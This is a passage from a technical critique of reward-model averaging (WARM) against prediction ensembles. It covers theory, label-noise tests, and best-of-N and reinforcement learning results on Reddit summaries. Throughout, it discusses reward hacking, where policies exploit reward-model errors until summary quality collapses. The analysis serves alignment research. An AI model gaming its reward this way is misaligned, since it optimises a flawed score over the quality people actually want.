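In the second row, the members are twice as far apart as in the first, and the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.04. In the third row, the members lie on opposite sides of the kink in the function, so the expansion no longer applies. Their parameters cancel, as in the earlier toy network.

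The expansion doesn't show which method is more accurate. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, derive an approximate formula for the difference in loss between averaged weights and an ensemble of two classifiers. For two reward models with equal weight and the Bradley-Terry loss, their formula simplifies to

$$L_{\text{WA}} - L_{\text{ens}} \approx \frac{1}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(d))\,d''\big]$$

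Here $d$ is the lead that the averaged model gives the preferred response, and $d''$ is the second derivative of that lead along the straight line from one member's weights to the other's. If $d''$ is negative, the lead halfway along the line is larger than the mean of the members' leads, and weight averaging has the lower loss. The ensemble has the lower loss if $d''$ is positive. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ makes pairs that the averaged model misranks count most.

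Wortsman and colleagues tested their original formula on image classifiers. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences when they excluded models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate. Those models had moved far from the pretrained weights.

### Linear mode connectivity

Fine-tuned models can be too far apart for the Taylor expansion to guarantee similar scores. In practice, weight averaging relies on a weaker property, linear mode connectivity. For two reward models and any $t$ between 0 and 1, Ramé and colleagues define it in *WARM* as

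$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-t)\,\phi_1 + t\,\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-t)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + t\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

where Acc is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. If the members score 76% and 75%, the model halfway between them must reach at least 75.5%. The condition concerns accuracy only, so the merged model could reach 75.5% while ranking different pairs correctly than the ensemble does.

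Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, use a looser definition based on loss. Every model on the line may be as bad as the worse of the two endpoints, plus a small tolerance. They also give a bound on the harm that averaging can do:

$$L(\bar\phi) - \frac{L(\phi_1)+L(\phi_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert^2$$

K measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a large network, K is unknown and could be large, so the bound is mainly useful for showing that the possible harm grows with the square of the distance.

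One reason averaging weights fails for separately trained networks is that the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A single layer of ten units has 3.6 million possible orderings.

Suppose one network's first unit detects useful detail and has an output weight of +1, while its second unit detects padding and has an output weight of −1. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks score each response identically, so averaging their predictions leaves the scores unchanged. Averaging their weights instead gives a network in which each unit responds to a blend of detail and padding, and each output weight is the mean of +1 and −1, so every response scores zero.

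On difficult tasks, this can happen even when both networks start from the same random weights. Wortsman and colleagues describe how Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet. The two models in a pair had the same initial weights and settings but were trained on the data in different orders, and interpolating their weights gave accuracy no better than chance. When the two models shared the early part of their training, averaging their weights did not reduce accuracy.

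A likely explanation is that pretraining determines most of what each unit detects, whereas random weights fix only the order of the units. Fine-tuning then changes the weights relatively little, so a given unit still detects much the same thing in every ensemble member.

Two models that share an architecture but were pretrained separately lack this correspondence. Algorithms can reorder one network's units to match the other's, but Song and Zheng report that the matched units' activations can still have different statistics, which need further correction. Models with different architectures have no one-to-one match between their parameters.

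### Closeness against diversity

The need for similar weights conflicts with the need for different errors. According to Song and Zheng, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that two models connected by a straight path of low loss compute their answers in similar ways. Models that rely on fundamentally different features have no such path. Because weight averaging requires such a path, it can lower the correlation between errors only so far.

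In the image experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, fine-tuning at low learning rates produced models so alike that neither ensembling nor weight averaging helped much. Moderate rates gave high accuracy with both methods. At high rates, the ensemble did better than the averaged model, but both did worse than at moderate rates. Averaging also helped more when the angle between the two models' changes from the pretrained weights was closer to 90 degrees.

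Ramé and colleagues found a similar limit in their 2022 paper. Averaged models outperformed their members by more when the members made errors on different images, as long as training settings stayed moderate. With extreme settings, or with different initial output layers, the averaged model could be worse than its members. In slides on *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues note that weight averaging matched or beat ensembling except when they skipped linear probing, the step that gives all members the same initial output layer.

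A developer can also check each member before including it. Wortsman and colleagues ranked their models by accuracy on held-out data and added them to the average one at a time, keeping a model only if the average's accuracy did not fall. This procedure kept 5 of 72 models in one experiment and 14 of 58 in another. *WARM* ranks members by individual accuracy, which wouldn't reveal a member that is accurate by itself but too far from the others to average well.

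### Why averaging weights favours widely learned features

The expansion above shows that there can be a slight difference between the two methods, and *WARM* offers an explanation for its direction. The explanation builds on *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023). That paper distinguishes invariant features, which predict the right answer everywhere, from spurious ones, whose correlation with the answer can disappear.

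In their example, two models classify animals as dogs, cows or camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. For a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the first model gives the three classes scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 and predicts "cow". The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6 and predicts "camel". The mean scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combination predicts "dog" although both models were wrong. Averaging either predictions or weights can produce this benefit when the models rely on different spurious features.

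The methods start to differ when some features are common to several members. In the model used in *WARM*, a response contains features $z_1, \dots, z_F$, and a label $y$ is 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. A member passes its input through two layers. The first switches each feature on or off, and the second gives each active feature an output weight. Let $f_{mj}$ be 1 if member $m$ has learned feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the features are orthogonal, meaning that they do not overlap, the member's score is

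$$r_m \approx y\sum_j f_{mj}\cdot f_{mj}\,|z_j|^2 = y\sum_j f_{mj}\,|z_j|^2$$

The factor $f_{mj}$ appears once for each layer, but squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing. Now suppose that $k_j$ of the M members have learned feature $j$. An ensemble averages their finished scores, so the feature's coefficient is $k_j/M$. Weight averaging takes the mean in each layer separately, and the feature then passes through both averaged layers:

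$$r_{\text{ens}} \approx y\sum_j \frac{k_j}{M}\,|z_j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{WA}} \approx y\sum_j \left(\frac{k_j}{M}\right)^2 |z_j|^2$$

| Members that learned the feature | Coefficient in the ensemble | Coefficient in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

As M grows, $k_j/M$ approaches $p_j$, the probability that a training run learns the feature. The coefficients then approach $p_j$ in the ensemble and $p_j^2$ in the averaged model. For features with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the more common feature counts 4.5 times as much as the rarer one in the ensemble and about 20 times as much in the averaged model (0.81 against 0.04).

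This can change which response scores higher. Suppose response A answers the question, which is a feature of strength 1 that 90% of runs learn to reward. Response B has a stylistic quirk of strength 5 that 20% of runs learn to reward. The ensemble gives A 0.9 and B 1.0, so it ranks B higher. The averaged model gives A 0.81 and B 0.2, so it ranks A higher.

Ramé and colleagues developed this argument to explain why, in their tests, weight averaging fitted deliberately wrong training labels less closely than ensembling did. A network can memorise a wrong label through incidental features, and different runs may use different ones. Any given run is then unlikely to use a particular feature, so that feature loses most of its weight in the averaged model. Ramé and colleagues also suggest that this makes the reward less sensitive to small changes in a response, which should make reinforcement learning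 more stable.

### How far the argument holds

The ratio of 20 applies only with an unlimited number of members. For finite M, the expected coefficient in the averaged model is

$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the ratio of the expected coefficients is about 7 with two members, 12 with six and 15 with ten. The preference for common features should therefore grow as a developer averages more members.

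Treating features as either on or off also exaggerates the difference. Suppose instead that each member learns a feature with strength $u$ in both layers. The ensemble's coefficient is then the mean of $u^2$, while the averaged model's is the square of the mean of $u$. The difference is the variance of $u$ across the members. For two members with strengths of 1 and 0, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25. But if the pretrained model already has the feature at strength 1 and fine-tuning raises it to 1.1 in only one member, the coefficients are 1.105 and 1.1025.

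The second case is probably closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights and find that the two methods agree on everything inherited from pretraining and on the effect of changing either layer alone. They differ only in the product of the two layers' changes, which is much smaller than either change when both are small. The contrast between $p$ and $p^2$ should therefore matter most for features that fine-tuning creates almost from nothing.

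Real networks have more than two layers, and Ramé and colleagues suggest that with L layers the coefficient would become $p^L$. With 32 layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would have a coefficient of 0.03, and a merged model would ignore almost every feature that some of its members had not learned. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that merged models are about as accurate as ensembles. The two-layer result is best read as an indication of which features gain and which lose.

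Real features also overlap, and the derivation has no terms for this. For example, longer responses tend to contain more detail, so a reward for detail is partly a reward for length.

Even if all the assumptions held, favouring common features would help only if most of them were sound. Lin and colleagues derive each method's expected accuracy under shift from the number of features that two models share. The table applies their formulas to two models that each learn 10 invariant and 20 spurious features, when each spurious feature has a 0.9 probability of taking a random value. The values in the table are an index that rises with accuracy, not percentages. The index for a single model is 2.68.

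| Features that both models learned | Averaged weights | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| 5 invariant, 1 spurious | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| 5 invariant, 5 spurious | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| 5 spurious | 2.38 | 3.39 |

Weight averaging is clearly better when the models share mostly invariant features. When they share only spurious ones, it is worse than a single model, while the ensemble is still an improvement. (The paper also gives a simpler rule for when weight averaging wins, but that rule disagrees with these formulas and would favour weight averaging in the third row.)

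Lin and colleagues conjecture that the features real models share are mostly invariant, because there are few invariant features to learn and many spurious ones. As a partial test, they combined CLIP, a pretrained image model, with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Weight averaging did better than ensembling on variants of ImageNet, where both models should have learned relevant invariant features. It did no better on datasets of places, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the model few such features.

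There is good reason to doubt the conjecture for reward models. All members learn from the same preference data, so as many of them can learn a misleading pattern as a sound one. Response length, for example, is easy to detect and often correlates with human approval. Suppose that every run learns to reward length but only half learn to check whether a response contradicts itself. Length then counts twice as much as consistency in the ensemble and four times as much in the averaged model. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that *WARM* would probably reproduce a preference for length that all its members had. Their algebra implies that averaging could strengthen that preference relative to subtler, correct features.

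*WARM* compares its argument to research on invariance, which looks for features that stay predictive across different environments. Runs on one dataset are weaker evidence than different environments, because every run trains on the same accidental patterns. The comparison would be more convincing if members learned from different datasets or groups of labellers, which Ramé and colleagues propose as an extension.

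### Smaller scores and the KL penalty

Because $p^2$ is never larger than $p$, the simplified model also predicts that weight averaging gives good and bad responses scores that are closer together than the ensemble's. Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't affect best-of-N, because their order stays the same. In reinforcement learning, smaller scores make a fixed KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. The ideal policy depends on $r/\lambda$, so multiplying every score by 0.8 has the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0125.

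Two policies trained with the same λ may therefore face different optimisation pressure. In *WARM*, the best λ was lower for the averaged model than for a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to reduced reward hacking, which lets the policy move further before quality falls. Smaller scores could explain part of the difference in λ, but not why the best policies also had a higher KL, because a change of scale alone would leave the best KL unchanged. Comparing policies at equal KL avoids the problem, as does rescaling each reward model's scores to the same spread on the starting policy's responses.

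It is unclear how much averaging weights shrinks scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that ensembles of image classifiers were better calibrated than single models, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but averaging weights did not give the same improvement. If averaging weights shrank the outputs strongly, it should have reduced overconfidence at least as much as ensembling did.

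A member can also dominate the combination if its weights are larger than the others'. In the two-layer model of Lin and colleagues, making a member's weights about 2.2 times as large in both layers makes its scores five times as large. In a prediction ensemble, a developer can correct this by dividing that member's scores by five. The correction is harder with merged weights, because the imbalance affects the earlier layers too.

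Lin and colleagues tested this by merging CLIP with an overconfident fine-tuned version. Reducing the fine-tuned model's share in the last layer alone left average accuracy on shifted data at 63.0%, while reducing it in every layer raised accuracy to 64.1%. They chose the best share separately for each test set, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. Fine-tuning with methods that prevent overconfidence, before any averaging, gave 64.9%. This suggests that developers should compare the spread of reward models' scores before merging them, especially if the models were trained at different learning rates.

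## Accuracy on shifted data and with wrong labels

In theory, a merged reward model should score responses almost the same way as an ensemble of its members, and perhaps slightly better on unfamiliar responses. The simplest check is to have both methods rank the same fixed set of response pairs, without training a policy. Ramé and colleagues did this in *WARM*, using two members at a time. The two methods performed nearly equally well on unfamiliar summaries. They differed most on training pairs with wrong labels, which the merged model fitted less closely.

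### The pairs to be ranked

The training data cover 123,000 Reddit posts, with about 5% held out for validation. PaLM-L, a larger language model, chose the better summary in each pair after writing out its reasoning. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. Accuracy in these tests therefore means agreement with PaLM-L. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which this procedure performed about as well as human labellers.

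The shifted test set has 92,000 pairs of summaries by several PaLM-XS models, sampled at high temperature, which makes the output more random. Some of these models had only been pretrained, while others had also gone through supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. Their summaries differ from the GPT-3 summaries in the training data, but the method of judging is the same. Combining models should help with this kind of shift.

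### Interpolating between two members

For each pair of members, Ramé and colleagues varied a mixing share $t$ from 0 to 1. Weight averaging uses one model with parameters $(1-t)\phi_1 + t\phi_2$, and the ensemble uses the score $(1-t)r_1 + t\,r_2$. At $t=0$ and $t=1$, both methods reduce to the same single member, so they can differ only in between. A straight line between the two members' accuracies shows the accuracy expected if mixing brought no benefit.

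They did this for four pairs, in order of increasing diversity:

| What differs | The two members |
|---|---|
| Length of training | Checkpoints after 8,000 and 10,000 steps of one run |
| Data order | Two runs with identical settings |
| Learning rate | Runs at 0.0001 and 0.00004 |
| Starting point (Baklava) | Runs from supervised checkpoints at 8,000 and 12,000 steps |

In all four cases, the curves for the two methods nearly coincide and rise above the straight line. The gain over the members is largest when the members are sufficiently diverse. But all the accuracies in these plots lie between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so combining two members added at most 0.7 points, and the two methods differ by less than that.

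The plots have no error bars. With 92,000 independent pairs and an accuracy of 76%, the standard error is 0.14 points. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs they rank differently affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagreed on 2% of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 points, and a gap of 0.1 points would be just detectable. These standard errors cover only the variation from the choice of test pairs. Each plot shows one pair of members, and training two new members could easily change the gap by more than that.

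Averaging the weights of more reward models doesn't change accuracy much. Ramé and colleagues averaged up to ten, adding them in different orders, and the plotted accuracies range from about 75.2% to 76.8%. Adding the most accurate models first worked reliably. A single PaLM-XS reward model, which was larger than the averaged models and pretrained separately, reached 80.1% on the same test set.

### The earlier results on images

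Ramé and colleagues read their interpolation plots as showing a slight advantage for weight averaging. They add that the advantage is more consistent in two 2022 papers on image classification. They also describe weight averaging as consistently better than ensembling under distribution shift, which is a stronger claim than the numbers in those papers support.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet. They tested combinations of these models on ImageNet and on five shifted datasets, which include sketches and unusual photographs. Some combinations use greedy selection, which leaves out models that lower accuracy on held-out data.

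| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Averaged weights, all models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Ensemble, all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Averaged weights, greedy selection | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble, greedy selection | 81.90% | 49.44% |

With all models included, the ensemble is 1.2 points more accurate on ImageNet, and the averaged weights are 0.7 points more accurate on the shifted data. With greedy selection, the averaged weights lead by 1.3 points on the shifted data, although the two greedy procedures may keep different models. However, the greedy weight average, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend, only ties with the full ensemble on that data.

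Their experiment with a much larger model, ViT-G, is better evidence that weight averaging has an advantage on shifted data. Greedy weight averaging and greedy ensembling scored about the same on ImageNet (90.94% and 90.93%), but weight averaging scored higher on the shifted datasets (85.02% and 84.33%). Its lead was statistically significant on four of the five. The ensemble did no better on the shifted datasets than the best single model chosen on held-out data, which scored 84.38%.

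Wortsman and colleagues also averaged language models, which are closer to reward models. On four text-classification tasks, averaged BERT and T5 models scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than the best single model. These results do not include an ensemble, so they do not show whether averaging or ensembling is better on text.

The second paper, *Diverse Weight Averaging*, used DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs and clip art, and the models train on all but one domain and are tested on the one left out. Ramé and colleagues combined 20 models and report these averages over the five collections:

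| Initial output layer | Single model | Ensemble | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Linear probing | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.6% |

With a random output layer, weight averaging was more accurate than ensembling on three collections but less accurate by 2.1 and 1.3 points on the other two, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to some bad runs. With linear probing, weight averaging was 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on four collections and 0.1 lower on the fifth. Few of these linear-probing gaps would be convincing alone, because both methods had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points over three data splits. The linear-probing results are the relevant ones for reward models, since the WARM recipe includes linear probing.

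Averaging the weights of 60 models, again with linear probing, brought DomainBed accuracy to 68.0%. Ramé and colleagues do not report a result for an ensemble of that size.

In 2022, Ramé and colleagues left the explanation of weight averaging's small advantage over ensembling for future work. A year later, Lin and colleagues proposed shared features as the cause.

### Training on swapped labels

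To make the difference between the methods clearer, Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, so that the worse summary was marked as preferred. They then trained new members and repeated the interpolation.

If the swapped pairs are a random sample, a learner with unlimited data would still rank every pair correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that the original label prefers the first summary. After the swap, the probability is

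$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

Wrong labels can lower the probability that a summary is labelled as the better of two from 0.9 to 0.7. In the Bradley-Terry model, this reduces its lead from 2.2 points to 0.85, but that summary still scores higher. These labels do harm because real data are limited, so a network can memorise individual errors, and doing so affects its scores for other summaries.

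The table shows how the methods rank on four sets of pairs and gives the approximate range of accuracies in the plots. Each range covers the two members and both ways of combining them. The last column covers eight more pairs of members from the appendix.

| Test pairs | Order of the methods | Main pair of members | Eight further pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Ensemble clearly higher | 45–49% | 32–58% |
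| Training pairs with correct labels | Ensemble slightly higher | 89.4–90.2% | 83.5–90.5% |
| Validation pairs | Weight averaging equal or slightly higher | 76.6–77.8% | 74–79% |
| Shifted test pairs | Weight averaging higher | 70.8–71.6% | 69.0–72.6% |

The first row shows the share of wrong labels that each model reproduces, so lower is better. A model that had memorised nothing, and ranked these pairs as well as it ranks validation pairs, would still agree with about 23% of the wrong labels through ordinary mistakes. The main pair's models agreed with 45% to 49%, so averaging the weights of two members removed only a small part of the memorisation.

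The choice of members made a much larger difference than the choice of method. Across the eight further pairs, the share of wrong labels reproduced ranges from about 32% to 58%. If the plots show the pairs in the same order each time, as their values suggest, the pair that memorised least (32% to 34%) was among the best on shifted data (71.8% to 72.6%), and the pair that memorised most (up to 58%) produced the lowest accuracy on shifted data (69.0%). The plots do not show the settings used for each pair, but a developer with unreliable labels could probably gain more from training settings that limit memorisation than from choosing between the two methods.

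### How much the difference matters

In the main plot, all the accuracies on shifted pairs lie within 0.8 points of each other. In a histogram that pools the differences between the methods, weight averaging ranges from 6 points less accurate than ensembling to about 2 points more accurate, depending on the set of pairs. Ramé and colleagues summarize the test by calling weight averaging "far better" than ensembling on shifted pairs, but their formula uses only the "greater than or equal to" sign, which fits the data better.

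Swapping a quarter of the labels reduced accuracy on shifted pairs from about 76% to about 71%. For the main pair, choosing weight averaging over ensembling could have recovered at most 0.8 of those 5 points. If a developer can find wrong labels, correcting them before training could help much more.

The repeats in the appendix make it less likely that the direction of the result is due to chance, since the pooled differences follow the same order as in the main plot. It is unclear how strongly the repeats support the result, because there is no significance test and pairs that share a member are not independent.

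The test may understate the advantage of weight averaging, because all the comparisons with an ensemble use two models and any preference for widely learned features should grow with more. Comparing an ensemble of six or ten reward models with the weight average of the same models on these 92,000 pairs would settle this without any new training.

The artificial noise has the opposite effect, because weight averaging handles randomly swapped labels well. Human errors are often systematic. For example, a tired labeller may prefer the longer summary, and averaging the weights does not remove a preference that every model has learned.

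Ramé and colleagues also conclude that ensembling does not improve robustness to wrong labels, but their evidence is mainly about memorised training pairs. A policy generates new responses, and the reward model needs to score those well. Coste and colleagues optimised policies against prediction ensembles and found that the ensembles still helped when 25% or 35% of the labels were wrong.

### Later comparisons

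Research since *WARM* mostly confirms that the two methods perform similarly when the members are compatible. *Merge and Guide* (2025) compares them for value models, which estimate the reward an unfinished response will get and can guide a language model as it generates text. The members were trained for different objectives, and the comparison measured the quality of the guided text. For one pair of objectives, the results were nearly identical. For another, a merged model did better than the ensemble across the whole range of trade-offs between the two objectives. For a third, the ensemble did slightly better with one of two types of value model.

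The two methods can differ more when members have different skills. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), four copies of a text encoder were each fine-tuned for a separate skill. Averaging their weights kept 52% of the gains from fine-tuning, while averaging their output probabilities kept 26%. The ensemble also included the original model, so the comparison is not quite equal. Using the answer of whichever model was most confident kept 54%, which suggests that the ensemble contained the right information but the other models diluted the specialist's answer in the average. This dilution is less of a problem when members are trained on the same preference data.

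Prediction ensembles can also gain accuracy from models whose weights cannot be averaged together. *BaseReward* (2025) averages the scores of several reward models for text and images. Adding another model raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7, which the paper attributes to greater diversity. Weighting the models by their validation accuracy had no clear advantage over a plain mean. The 2-point gain is larger than any gap between prediction ensembling and weight averaging in the main plots of *WARM*, although the benchmarks differ.

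### From fixed pairs to a policy's search

Accuracy on fixed pairs weights every pair equally, whereas optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one in 1,000 responses from a policy. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so fixing the fault would raise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But in best-of-N with N = 1,000, at least one of these responses appears for 63% of prompts, and best-of-N then selects one. With N = 8, this happens for only 0.8%.

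The shifted test set in *WARM* includes summaries from policies trained by RLHF, so it covers some of the text that optimisation produces. However, Ramé and colleagues used this set to choose which reward models to average, so those policies had not been trained against the averaged model and could not have learned to exploit its particular errors.

Reward models can rank differently by accuracy than by the quality of the summaries they select. In a best-of-N test with summaries from a T5 policy, the reward model with the second-highest accuracy on the shifted pairs selected better summaries than the one with the highest.

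## Results when a policy is optimised against the combined reward

Averaging the weights of two reward models and averaging their predictions gave nearly the same accuracy on fixed pairs. The gap seems to widen when a policy is optimised for high scores. Ramé and colleagues tested both methods in best-of-N sampling and in reinforcement learning, and weight averaging did better in both. However, they never tested an ensemble of more than two members, and their best-known result, a win rate of 79.4%, compares weight averaging with a single reward model. In later experiments with other models, the advantage of weight averaging was less clear.

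### How the WARM experiments measured quality

Two models replaced human judges. The larger PaLM-XS reward model, which ranks 80.1% of the shifted pairs correctly, served as the reference and scored each summary. PaLM-L, the language model that had labelled the training data, compared summaries in pairs to produce win rates.

The reference model ranks one pair in five wrongly, and its accuracy on text from late in a reinforcement learning run is unknown. If PaLM-L favours long summaries, for example, the members learn to favour them too, and the resulting long summaries raise the win rates even if they are no better. The two evaluators broadly agree on which methods do best, but this is only partly reassuring because the reference model's 80.1% accuracy is itself a measure of agreement with PaLM-L.

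The single reward models in the comparison are the two most accurate members. The ensemble of two and the weight average of two both combine these models, so they differ only in method.

### Best-of-N

A starting policy based on PaLM generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and one based on T5 generated 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Ramé and colleagues ran the experiment with members trained on the original labels and again with members trained after 25% of the labels were swapped.

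In all four cases, the reference model gave the highest scores to the summaries chosen by the weight average of six. The weight average of two came next, ahead of the ensemble and both single members. The table gives approximate values from the ranges of the plots. The last column shows the largest gain over the most accurate single member.

| Summaries | Training labels | Reference scores | Largest gain |
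|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, N up to 8 | Original | 4.0 to 5.75 | 0.14 |
| PaLM, N up to 8 | 25% swapped | 3.0 to 5.0 | 0.25 |
| T5, N up to 1,000 | Original | 3 to 7 | 0.35 |
| T5, N up to 1,000 | 25% swapped | 3.0 to 6.5 | 0.6 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among more summaries. With the original labels, increasing N raised the reference score by nearly 2 points for PaLM and about 4 points for T5. Averaging six sets of weights added less than a tenth of that. With swapped labels, the gain from averaging was nearly twice as large, which is expected if averaging removes some of the memorised errors. For T5 with the original labels, part of the gain from averaging came from the choice of baseline, since the second most accurate member selected better summaries than the most accurate one.

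PaLM-L also favoured weight averaging. It preferred the summaries chosen by this method to randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. Every other method won less than half of its comparisons against the weight average of six reward models. The lowest win rates in the plots are about 38% with the original labels and 30% with swapped labels.

Reward hacking never became severe enough in these tests to make the summaries worse. With T5, quality kept improving up to N = 1,000, a KL of 5.9 nats. The best-of-N results therefore show which reward model chooses better among ordinary samples, but they are weak evidence of which would better resist reward hacking under stronger optimisation.

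Ramé and colleagues also repeated the T5 test in the style of Gao and colleagues, using training labels from the reference model. The members then learned to predict the same scores that later measured quality, so disagreement between PaLM-L and the reference model could not affect the result. Weight averaging again came first, but its largest gain was only about 0.125. Part of the larger gain in the main test may therefore depend on the source of the labels. However, the two gains are hard to compare directly because changing the labels also changed how much the members differed from one another.

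### Reinforcement learning

The policy and its value network were PaLM-XS models that started from the same supervised fine-tuning. Both were trained on batches of 128 summaries with a modified version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The main runs used a KL penalty λ of 0.003 with the original labels and 0.01 with swapped labels. Further runs with the original labels used 0.001 and 0.01. The values below are again approximate and cover all the reward models in each plot.

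| Training labels | λ | Steps | Highest KL | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 8,000 | 2,000 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Original | 0.003 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3 to 11 |
| Original | 0.01 | 17,500 | 700 | 2 to 10 |
| 25% swapped | 0.01 | 10,000 | 175 | 4 to 7 |

In the main runs with the original labels, the reference score rose and then collapsed. It collapsed early for the policies trained against single members and for the one trained against the ensemble of two. Averaging the weights of the same two members gave a clearly higher reference score than ensembling them. Averaging six members raised the score further and delayed the collapse. The order was the same with swapped labels, where Ramé and colleagues tested averages of two and six members but not ten.

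At the same λ of 0.01, swapping labels lowered the best reference score from about 10 to about 7, and the policy stayed much closer to its starting point. Worse reward models are one cause, and the shorter run may be another. A third is the scale of the rewards. Wrong labels shrink the margins a reward model learns between preferred and rejected responses, so the same λ restrains the policy more.

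### What the 79.4% win rate compares

After 3,500 steps with λ at 0.003, the policy trained on the weight average of six reward models beat the starting policy in 99.8% of comparisons, the highest rate of any policy. Ramé and colleagues then compared it with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the most accurate single member. The weight-average policy won 79.4% of these comparisons, as judged by PaLM-L.

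The starting policy is too weak an opponent to distinguish between good policies. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 79.4% is a lead of about 1.35 points, and 99.8% is a lead of 6.2. If PaLM-L's choices followed that model, the single-member policy would be about 4.9 points ahead of the starting policy and would beat it 99.2% of the time. Most of the improvement would then come from reinforcement learning with any reasonable reward model, though the calculation is very sensitive to small errors in win rates near 100%.

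The 79.4% also applies to two particular checkpoints. Averages of two members also beat the same single-member policy over a wide range of training steps. Another plot compares the six-member policy with the single-member one after the same number of steps, for all three values of λ. Its axis runs from 20% to 80%, which suggests the single-member policy was better at some points.

No comparable figure exists for weight averaging against an ensemble. The policy trained on the ensemble won less than half of its comparisons with the best six-member policy, but the paper doesn't give the exact rate. It also gives no win rate between the policy trained on the average of two members and the policy trained on the ensemble of the same two, which is the most important comparison between the methods.

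### Why ten members did no better than six

The weight average of ten delayed the collapse further but did not produce a better policy at its peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four members limited its peak performance because they were less accurate on the shifted pairs than the first six. This is plausible, but diminishing returns from adding members could produce the same result. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging six leaves 67% of a single member's variance and averaging ten leaves 64%. Comparing averages of six and ten equally accurate members would help distinguish the two explanations.

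A later collapse in quality is useful even if the peak is no higher. Ramé and colleagues could see when quality peaked because they had a reference model, but a developer who sees only the rising reward has to guess when to stop optimising. A poor guess does less harm if quality stays high for longer.

### Limits of the comparison with ensembles

Ramé and colleagues limited the ensemble to two members "for computational reasons". Comparing a weight average of six members with an ensemble of two therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of members. An ensemble would also improve with more members. At a correlation of 0.6 between members, going from two to six would cut the variance from 80% to 67% of a single member's.

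The missing comparison would not have taken much compute. For the reinforcement learning run that produced the best policy, the extra scoring for six members would have taken about 5% of the compute already used to train them, by the earlier estimate. In best-of-N, the two policies generated 1.12 million summaries. Scoring these with four more members takes about 4.5 million forward passes, while training one member takes the equivalent of 7.7 million. Memory may have been the obstacle in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N the members can be loaded one at a time to score the summaries.

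Weight averaging also does better in the fair comparison, where each method combines two members. The gap in reinforcement learning is surprisingly wide, given that the two methods were almost equally accurate on fixed pairs. This may be because averaged weights are less sensitive to small changes, as Ramé and colleagues expect, but they did not measure that sensitivity. The gap could also be due to chance, since reinforcement learning can vary considerably from run to run and the plots show one curve per method without error bars.

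If the averaged model gives smaller scores, the same λ would restrain the policy more, which could also delay the collapse. The experimental details do not mention rescaling the rewards to a common spread. But scale probably does not explain the whole gap, because weight averaging also had higher reference scores at the same KL.

All of these results come from one laboratory, which used small models on one task, summarising Reddit posts. The PaLM models are not public, so outside researchers can test the method on other models but cannot repeat the original experiment.

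### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* compares WARM with prediction ensembles on open models, although its main purpose is to test another way of averaging weights. It starts from a single language model and makes eight copies of its feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. During training, one copy, the shared expert, handles every token and contributes 75% of the layer's output. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven experts for each token, and they contribute the remaining 25%. After training, the eight experts in each layer merge into one:

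$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 0.25$$

Here $\Theta_0$ holds the parameters of the shared expert, and $g_e$ is the weight of each other expert. These weights start out equal, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs adjusts them. If the calibration uses Adam, as the rest of the training does, 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 can hardly change them by more than a few percent. The result is therefore close to a fixed average weighted heavily towards the shared expert.

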